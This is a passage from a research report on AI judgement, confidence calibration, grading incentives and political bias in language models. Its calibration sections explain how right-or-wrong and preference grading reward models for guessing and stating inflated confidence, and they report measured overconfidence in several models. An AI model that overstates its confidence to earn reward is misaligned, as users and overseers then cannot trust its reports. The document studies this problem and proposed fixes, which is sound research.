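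**Noisy answer keys.** When experts disagree about the right answer, even a perfect judge will lose marks. Both benchmarks have this problem, but the ceiling of 91 on the index already allows for it, and correcting for it on TASTE raised the model's rate only from 60% to 64%. Noise makes models look worse than they are, but it doesn't explain most of the difference. It could matter more in training, where inconsistent grades give the model a weaker signal to learn from.

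**Trial and error.** Models may also do well on checkable tasks because they can check their work as they go. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again repeatedly, but it has no similar test for a philosophical argument. Cooper and colleagues cite a METR report from early 2026 that found agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts, but were exceptionally strong where progress is "cheap to verify and many approaches can be tried cheaply". This explanation doesn't depend on training having favoured checkable tasks, because two equally good reasoners will get different results if only one can see which attempts fail.

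Researchers could test this by making a model write programs in one attempt, without running them. If trial and error helps explain why models do better at programming than at judgement tasks, the gap should shrink. Yin and colleagues' models improved at mathematics and programming even though they answered in a single attempt without tools, so trial and error during use can't be the only reason. It probably matters much more for the long tasks on METR's chart, where an agent has hours to find and fix its mistakes.

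Training on checkable answers is probably a large part of why models improved so fast at mathematics and programming. Their weak results on judgement seem to have more mixed causes, whose importance probably varies with the task. Missing context could explain much of their failure to design useful evaluations for METR, but it is a poor explanation for why they overrate bad critiques.

### Whether the gap will last

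Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). Newsroom America reports that Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks in METR's new results. The philosopher Toby Ord likewise argues that the gap may last. On this view, every improvement in training against an answer key helps most on tasks that have one, so checkable abilities should keep improving faster than other abilities.

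Others expect all abilities to rise together, because better pretraining and larger models help with nearly everything. Some forecasts rely on this view when they convert a model's general score across many benchmarks into a METR-style time horizon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with data from inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI sees in its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that the gap between forecasts and real use was growing. This is evidence against treating benchmark progress as a guide to research work in general, but real work differs from the benchmarks in many ways besides needing more judgement.

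The steady rise of the Conceptual Reasoning Index supports the view that abilities rise together. The index had not flattened by 2026, as it would have if conceptual reasoning had stalled while mathematics and programming improved. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA scores will start to approach their ceiling in about August 2027.

The index rises in a straight line and METR's time horizon rises exponentially, but the shapes depend on the units. In METR's formula, a model's ability is log H, where H is the time horizon, so a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months means that ability rises in a straight line. If METR plotted log H and Cooper and colleagues kept their present scale, both charts would show straight lines. Nobody has established how many points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so the two charts can't show whether judgement is falling further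 behind.

A fairer comparison is the number of years between models reaching expert level on a checkable task and reaching it on a similar judgement task. The index allows a rough version of this. Models had nearly reached the ceiling on DTBench's decision theory questions by August 2026, and if the estimate for LMCA is right, they will approach the level of its expert raters about a year later. That lag would be a much smaller obstacle than the word "chasm" suggests. If LMCA scores level off at 70 instead, Kapoor and colleagues will have a much stronger case.

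The results for research proposals give less reason for optimism. Almost all of the models on TASTE scored within the range that guessing would produce, and the newer models in the November rerun did no better. But TASTE has only 92 pairs, which would make real progress hard to detect. Researchers would need about 350 pairs for each model, nearly four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% between two models.

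## What grading teaches a model about its own confidence

A model with weak judgement does less harm if it expresses doubt about the answers it gets wrong. A well-calibrated model does this reliably. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested calibration on unsolved mathematics. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. Eight turned out to be solved already and five had faulty statements, leaving 87.

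| Stated confidence | Conjectures | Average stated confidence | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The stated probabilities add up to about 54 solutions, and the model found nine. That is a remarkable result in mathematics and a very poor one in calibration. The ranking was better than the numbers, though. A solved conjecture had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one 71% of the time, so a mathematician could still use the ratings to decide what to try first. (The list contained only problems that the model rated highly, which favours overestimates, so the gap might be smaller on conjectures picked at random.)

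Researchers often summarise such a table with the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each band, weighted by the number of answers in the band. Here it is 0.51, or 51 percentage points. A low error doesn't by itself make confidence useful. A model that stated 10% for every conjecture would have an error near zero but wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

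### Before and after post-training

Models are often well calibrated after pretraining but lose some of that calibration in later training. GPT-4 is the best-known case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two charts of its calibration from OpenAI's 2023 report. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were right. Afterwards the match was clearly worse. The charts show token probabilities, which can differ from the confidence a model states when asked.

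Pretraining favours calibration because its penalty is −log(probability of the actual text). Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 90% and the only alternative 10%, on questions where the preferred answer is right 60% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.98. Lowering 90% to 60% would cut the penalty to 0.67, so training pushes the probability towards the true rate.

When correctness is rewarded and the model can't tell which of these questions are the exceptions, the preferred answer gets an average reward of 0.6 and the alternative 0.4, so the model maximizes its reward by always giving the preferred answer. With β = 0.1, the exact solution from the start of the report raises the preferred answer's probability from 60% to 92%, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

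Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, make this argument for both reinforcement learning and DPO. They also took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning and trained it further on example answers. Its average calibration error over seven tests fell from 0.163 to 0.034, while further training with GRPO or DPO made its confidence less reliable. The examples came from the same seven tasks, so the experiment shows that the damage can be repaired, but not that the repair extends to new subjects.

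Two other comparisons had broadly similar results. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a version of a Mistral model trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the pretrained version and one trained only on demonstrations were better calibrated. The effect was milder in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), where GRPO raised accuracy but did not fix calibration, and most confidence scores stayed near 100%.

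### Models of 2025 and 2026

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, most released in 2024 and 2025, to state their confidence. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on hard logic questions and underconfident on easy science and reading questions, as people tend to be. A good average can therefore hide errors in both directions.

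One test asks a model to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess is close. On the hardest version, the models stated 34% when the true figure was about 10%. But models marketed for reasoning had an average calibration error of 0.037 on this test, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. Reasoning models usually go through a lot of RLVR, so this result is evidence against the view that reinforcement learning always ruins calibration. However, the test may overstate how well calibrated they are, because a model can work out these probabilities from mortality tables without detecting its own mistakes.

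ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and compared their Brier scores, the squared error used earlier for forecasts. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105), but five models did worse than the guesser. Larger models in the same family generally did better, and so did GPT-5 when it reasoned for longer.

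Some newer models are still overconfident. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated but became mildly overconfident when the researchers buried the evidence it needed.

A model that sounds too confident may still have internal information about how likely its answer is to be wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but it was almost unrelated to the internal direction that controlled stated confidence. The problem may therefore be partly that training does little to reward models for reporting this signal.

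### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Some false answers are hard to avoid in pretraining. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid those errors by answering "I don't know", but most grading discourages this.

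Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance.

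They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and charging t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model with a chance c of being right, answering is then worth:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering. (The paper gives the cost at this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

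| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

A small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web page about the paper, compares two of the company's models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. o4-mini is ahead on ordinary accuracy, but it would fall behind if 0.05 points were deducted for each wrong answer.

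Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual knowledge that penalises wrong guesses. When the benchmark launched, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning that they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The highest score the company lists has since risen to 54, for Gemini 4 Carbon. A model can raise its score by knowing more or by guessing less, so the rise doesn't show how much the models' tendency to guess has changed.

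Telling a trained model the penalty for wrong answers barely changes how often it answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer, and let them decline to answer. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, but the models kept answering almost every question at every penalty.

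When the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using each model's stated confidence, all ten models scored better. But at high penalties every model still scored below zero, which is worse than refusing every question. The models' stated confidence was somewhat informative, but it was too high on many of the wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want developers to optimise for such scores, and these models had been trained without them, so the results don't rule out their proposal.

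The guessing argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but not why they sound certain, because a right-or-wrong grader gives a correct answer the same mark whether it is worded as certain or as a guess.

### Rewards for sounding sure

Tone does affect preference grading: the crowdworkers described earlier rated assertive answers higher. If graders pick the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, training can make the model use the confident wording nearly every time, as in the earlier 60/40 example.

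*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) points out that the usual preference objectives, including DPO's, contain no term that rewards honest confidence. Graders could in principle reward it by preferring answers with the right amount of doubt, but they would have to know how likely each answer was to be right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) discusses work by Leng and colleagues, who tried including stated confidence in the reward model's training data.

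### Putting confidence into the reward

Damani and colleagues themselves added confidence to RLVR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

R = o − (q − o)²

A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81. To see why honesty pays, let p be the true chance that the answer is right. Averaging over the two outcomes gives:

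expected R = p² − (q − p)²

The second term penalizes any gap between the model's stated confidence, q, and its true chance of being right, p, and is zero only when q = p. With p = 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.24 for stating 95% and 0.27 for stating 30%. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model earned only −(q − o)², it could get a perfect score of 0 by giving a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence. Under the combined reward, that answer still earns 0, but an honest attempt earns p² on average. The choice of penalty also matters. With the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, an honest 60% answer would earn about −0.07 on average, which is less than the absurd answer would earn.

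The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters in two separate experiments. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks for facts spread over several paragraphs, with some of the needed paragraphs removed. The other used 15,000 maths problems. The researchers then tested each model on similar questions and on several unfamiliar sets.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
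|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: with confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths: with confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The confidence reward barely reduced accuracy on familiar questions and greatly improved calibration. Ordinary RLVR also reduced calibration error on those questions, probably because the model stayed very confident while its accuracy rose closer to its confidence. On unfamiliar questions, its accuracy rose much less and its calibration error grew.

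Part of the improvement came from having the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Without the analysis, the error on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03. But most of the improvement came from the reward, since asking the ordinary RLVR model for the same analysis only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

An average gap of 21 to 25 points on unfamiliar questions is still large. Later papers also found technical problems. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that this reward made training unstable and pushed stated confidence towards the extremes, and proposes training the answer and the confidence separately. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that GRPO learns only from the confidence values the model happens to produce. If a model states 95% in every attempt at a question, GRPO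 has no lower-confidence attempt to reward.

### Questions with no outcome

All these scores require an outcome, o. If a model states 80% confidence that closing the high street to cars would be just, no later event will show whether o is 1 or 0. Even if moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them, as some philosophers hold, nobody can collect a hundred moral claims that a model rated at 80% and look up whether 80 of them were true.

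Developers could grade the model against people's opinions instead of the outcome. If 60% of residents favour closure and the reward depends on the vote of a resident picked at random, the model earns the highest average reward by stating 60% confidence. A model trained this way learns to predict a poll, and its 60% is calibrated only as an estimate of the share of residents who favour closure.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) states that the confidence and the correctness must refer to the same proposition. This can fail even on factual questions. Models were told in the prompt to report zero confidence if they had declined to answer, but two Claude models often reported figures such as 0.95 to 0.98 when they declined. They were probably reporting their confidence that declining was the right decision, so comparing those figures with the correct answer would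 have been meaningless.

The council can still test the model on many questions related to the value judgement. It can ask for the probability that shop sales will fall by more than 10% within a year, then score the forecast when the year is over. It can ask what share of residents, or of transport economists, would support the closure, then survey them. It can also check whether the model's probabilities are consistent. An 80% chance that the closure would be just and a 50% chance that it would be unjust are not, because they add up to more than 100%. A model with bad values could pass this last test fairly easily, because its opinions can be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

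### Whether calibration carries over

A model calibrated on facts might also be suitably unsure about contested questions if it had learned something general, such as lowering its confidence when there are strong reasons on each side. But the signs of uncertainty differ, because a HotpotQA question warrants doubt when a paragraph is missing, while a model could have every relevant fact about the high street and still face a real dispute.

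The nearest evidence comes from judgements for which human ratings serve as the answer. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had eight models rate texts on 14 qualities, such as politeness and argument quality, and estimate how likely each rating was to be close to the human one. GPT-5-mini's rankings of the texts were the closest to people's, but its average calibration error was 0.47.

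Relying on that kind of confidence can make results worse. In a case study, the researchers used GPT-5-nano to label statements by the US central bank's rate-setting committee, then estimated how strongly the committee's stance followed inflation. Human labels gave a slope of 0.086 and the model's labels gave 0.048. Keeping only the labels with confidence above 90 reduced the slope to 0.026, further from the human result.

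The models' calibration error was often above 0.4, and rescaling their confidence with 1,000 human-labelled examples for each dataset cut it to below 0.03. The most effective methods did this largely by giving every rating nearly the same confidence. This has the same weakness as stating 10% for every conjecture, because the confidence barely helps distinguish right ratings from wrong ones.

Guessing a writer's age is another judgement with a known answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that for five of six leading models, stated confidence either gave no useful information about correctness or tended to be higher when the model was wrong. Confidence varied mostly from one model to another.

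These two studies tested existing models rather than training any with a confidence reward, so they don't show whether such training would help with judgement. Damani and colleagues did test whether the effects of this training transferred to unfamiliar questions, but those questions all had answer keys. A direct test would be to train a model's confidence on factual questions, then have it predict experts' ratings of philosophical arguments and state how close each prediction was likely to be. Good results would show that calibration extends to predicting expert opinion, but not that it extends to the value judgements themselves.

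Until somebody runs such a test, a model's good record on factual questions is weak support for a percentage it attaches to a moral claim. That record may also make the percentage more persuasive than it should be. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), which excludes subjective advice from its tests, warns that people may put too much trust in a precise number even when a model is well calibrated on average.

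## Where a model's opinions come from and how far they can be relied on

Suppose a model tells the council that closing the high street to cars would be unjust. How far the council can rely on this opinion depends partly on which part of the model's training produced it. Pretraining text contains arguments for and against almost any policy, and it determines how readily the model writes each one. Raters' choices and written principles then shift those tendencies, and some companies add training that discourages political opinions.

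### Tracing an opinion to its source

Researchers can look for the source of a political tilt by testing a model before and after each stage of training. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Santurkar and colleagues, who found that pretrained models moved left after fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning caused the shift, but because it usually aims at helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, the result doesn't show which of these aims was responsible.

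Fulay and colleagues tested three public reward models on their own. Developers had trained these models on people's preferences. The researchers had them score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. All three gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements. Raters' politics are one possible cause, but much of the preference data isn't about politics, so the reward models may be applying patterns they learned elsewhere.

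Written principles are easier to trace because companies publish some of them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. One is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is respecting traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views.

A company can also aim for particular views in its model. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Most of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, differed sharply on migration, crime and gender. Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his political views, and Moa Johansson, one of the researchers,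 sees more of those values in its texts. The study compared finished models, so it can't show which stage of Grok's training caused the difference.

A model's opinion may also come partly from the user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports on 160 Americans who put the same questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts just before the midterm elections. They asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off, and two model judges rated the answers without knowing whether memory was on. Memory moved answers towards the user's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small shift, and the analysis is preliminary. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, both with memory on. In one example, a Michigan Democrat got an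 answer rated as balanced with memory off and a recommendation to vote for the Democrat with it on. But a single pair of answers can differ by chance, because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary.

### A political tilt from training on facts

Fulay and colleagues tested whether training on facts avoids the political tilt that preference data may introduce. They trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, using three existing datasets and one they made themselves. The existing datasets covered science, facts from Wikipedia and questions that tend to draw false answers from models. The fourth contained 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had written. The researchers started from pretrained models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, none of which had been trained on preference data.

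In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model gave left-leaning statements higher average scores, and larger models usually had a bigger tilt.

The tilt varied a lot by topic. In this table, a negative number means that the left-leaning statement scored higher. (The two kinds of reward model use different scales, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on truth |
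|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The tilt appeared even though Fulay and colleagues had removed the political material they found in the "factual" datasets before training the models. To find it, they searched for political keywords, read the matches and had GPT-3.5 check a sample. The political material, which included 35 science questions about climate change, made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of each of the others.

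Wording could also explain the tilt. If false statements and right-leaning statements both happened to use "not" more often, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing the word. To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words, which should have shown the same tilt if wording were the cause. It did on the statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini, but not on the other three datasets, so wording probably explains only a small part of the result.

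The paper does not test whether the tilt comes from real links between facts and political positions. Many political statements rest partly on factual claims. One of the left-leaning statements is that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and its right-leaning partner is that subsidies distort the market. A model that had learned to recognise truth might favour whichever side had the better evidence. But the table gives some reason to doubt that this is the main cause. Among the models trained on truth, the tilt was over three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, where the scientific evidence is much more one-sided. A direct test would compare pairs of statements that differ over facts with pairs that differ only over values. If the tilt were just as strong in the pairs that differ only over values, facts could not explain it.

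The test statements may also explain part of the result, since GPT-3.5 wrote all of them. A small model used to check them gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 81% of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only a 65% probability of being conservative. The right-leaning statements were therefore less typical of the views they were meant to represent.

The experiment shows that a reward for truth can favour one side of a value dispute without anybody intending it. It doesn't show that left-leaning positions are true, or that the factual datasets were biased. The models were small, and nobody has established whether the same thing happens in the much larger ones that companies train now.

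### Accuracy and stability

An opinion can be reliable in at least four senses. Its factual parts can be accurate, it can stay the same when somebody rewords the question, it can match what a group of people think, and the reasoning behind it can be good. An opinion can easily be reliable in one sense but not another. For example, a model that sided with drivers on every question would give the same opinion however the question was worded, but its reasoning could still be poor.

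Political answers contain many factual claims, and only those can be judged for accuracy. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites a *Washington Post* test from October 2026 in which chatbots sometimes invented electoral races or misidentified candidates. Web search can help with recent facts. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions about the US midterms, though these figures don't measure how often the answers were right.

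Researchers have often studied the stability of models' political opinions with the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis and a social one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that most of these studies had forced models to pick one of the test's multiple-choice answers. Models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose. Their answers also changed with how they were forced to choose and how the statement was worded, and changed again when they could answer at length, as they do for real users.

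In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined three assumptions behind similar surveys of models' cultural values: that a result reflects the model and not the design of the test, that a model's match with a culture on a few issues predicts its match on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They found significant limitations in the survey approach.

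There is also evidence that models have a stable political tendency. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models in 300 set-ups that varied the language, instructions, answer format and order of the options. Most of the models leaned libertarian-left on average, although the set-up strongly affected their positions. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Rozado's finding that models' political bias runs in the same direction across different questionnaires.

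These findings are compatible. Suppose a model favours closing the high street in response to 65% of the wordings of a question. A researcher who tries 300 wordings will almost certainly detect the lean, but someone who tries only one, as users usually do, will get the opposite answer 35% of the time.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that models have coherent value systems of their own and don't just repeat biases in the training data. It has a model choose between outcomes, then calculates utilities, which are numbers that rank the outcomes and account for the choices. Preferences are coherent if, for example, a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But coherent preferences aren't necessarily stable. A model could rank outcomes consistently when it has to pick between pairs, and in a different but equally consistent order when it answers at length. So the claim that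 larger models have coherent preferences doesn't refute Röttger and colleagues unless the same ranking appears in both formats.

ACCoRD, the consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, checks opinions against the rules of logic and probability. For example, one copy of a model might give a 40% chance that the closure will reduce sales, while another gives a 50% chance that it will reduce sales and put a shop out of business. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because the second outcome requires the first and so can't be more likely. The dataset has nearly 14,000 such constraints of 18 types, all written by models, but Cooper and colleagues count only the 567 that they checked by hand. In August 2026 the best models were still well below full consistency. Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a good reason not to trust the model's reasoning on those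 questions by default.

Another way to test stability is to change a detail that shouldn't matter. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about international conflicts, with different countries involved in each version. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of pairs, a larger Qwen model did so in 14.2%, and the other models did so in at most 2.8%. This instability is more worrying than a change caused by the answer format, because it suggests that the model applies different standards to different countries.

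### Whose views the answers match

Reliability can also mean how well a model's opinion reflects what people think. In the five-country survey described earlier, nearly all models' answers shared a position held by only 41% of people, so a typical model answer is a poor guide to public opinion.

Asking a model to speak for a particular country may not fix this. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), models gave very similar answers for different countries, near the middle of almost every scale, and these answers differed markedly from the countries' measured values.

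A model that takes a middle position does not necessarily represent public opinion. If 45% of a town wants the high street closed every day, 45% wants no change and 10% wants it closed at weekends, a model that recommends weekends matches the first choice of one resident in ten. The Swedish result has the same limitation. It shows that most models' texts favoured no single party, but it does not show that they reflected what Swedish voters wanted.

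Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. Partisans' tendency to think that a balanced source favours the other side can't explain why Democrats saw a slant towards their own. More users trusted the answers when the researchers prompted models to be neutral, though that doesn't necessarily mean the answers were more accurate.

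### Reasoning beyond the verdict

A model can match people's moral verdicts without having good reasons for them. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compare this to predicting people's answers to maths questions, which would require copying their mistakes. They also cite researchers who reversed models' ethical verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

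Kilov and colleagues divided moral judgement into five tasks: finding the features of a case that matter, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching an overall conclusion and noticing what further information would help. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, performed these tasks for 12 cases from published collections. Members of the public did the same, and the researchers chose the best of their responses to each case. Another 590 people then compared responses in pairs.

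No model did significantly worse than the public on any task, and four did better at finding the features that mattered. GPT-4o's advantage on that task was 0.33 on the Bradley–Terry scale, which corresponds to winning about 58% of comparisons.

However, published cases usually contain only relevant details. For a second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that mixed morally relevant details with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant details. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's win rate fell from about 53% of comparisons to about 41%. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, so the weakness was mainly in noticing what mattered. A model with this weakness might argue well about the high street but overlook a line in a long consultation report about customers who can only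 reach the pharmacy by car.

The reversal is less certain than it looks because the second experiment also used different members of the public and different raters, and GPT-4o had helped rewrite the cases. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The researchers also included responses from professional philosophers, which the raters did not judge to be better than the public's on any of the five tasks. Philosophical training may add little to everyday moral judgement, or raters without that training may fail to recognise what it adds. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

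### How companies and governments grade political answers

Developers have started to grade political answers systematically, mostly for even-handedness and much less for whether the opinions are sound. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looks for five faults:

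- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side of a dispute
- refusing to answer without a good reason

GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Charged liberal prompts affected objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard, did not score zero.

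OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 200 were political, the estimate would allow for bias in up to 2% of those responses.

Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing from opposing sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

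| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It was also working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle freedom of expression.

When used as graders, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while people in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85%. But the two models differed over what counts as fair. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt had asked. The two graders' scores differed most for Llama 4, so its low score depends partly on how a grader treats responses that politely avoid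 the request.

The test also rewards equal treatment where the evidence may be unequal. If a user asks for the research behind a well-supported claim in one prompt and a poorly supported claim in its pair, an accurate model should give a stronger answer to the first. Anthropic separately asks its models to be factually accurate, but this score doesn't measure accuracy. The company acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

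*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), a US executive order, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful about facts and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

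The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as its example of an ideological dogma, and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it includes. Critics can object that calling one side's concepts dogma takes a side in the dispute. Defenders can reply that the order's general rule covers any dogma, and that the order was a response to real errors, such as an image model that changed the race of the US Founding Fathers. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, argued that the order would promote censorship and make AI less reliable.

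The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restates the neutrality principle without the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must ask vendors for items such as a summary of the model's training and a way for users to report biased answers, and may also ask for the results of bias tests with paired prompts. The rules set no pass mark for those tests. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter applying the rules to its own purchases.

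### Whether neutrality is itself neutral

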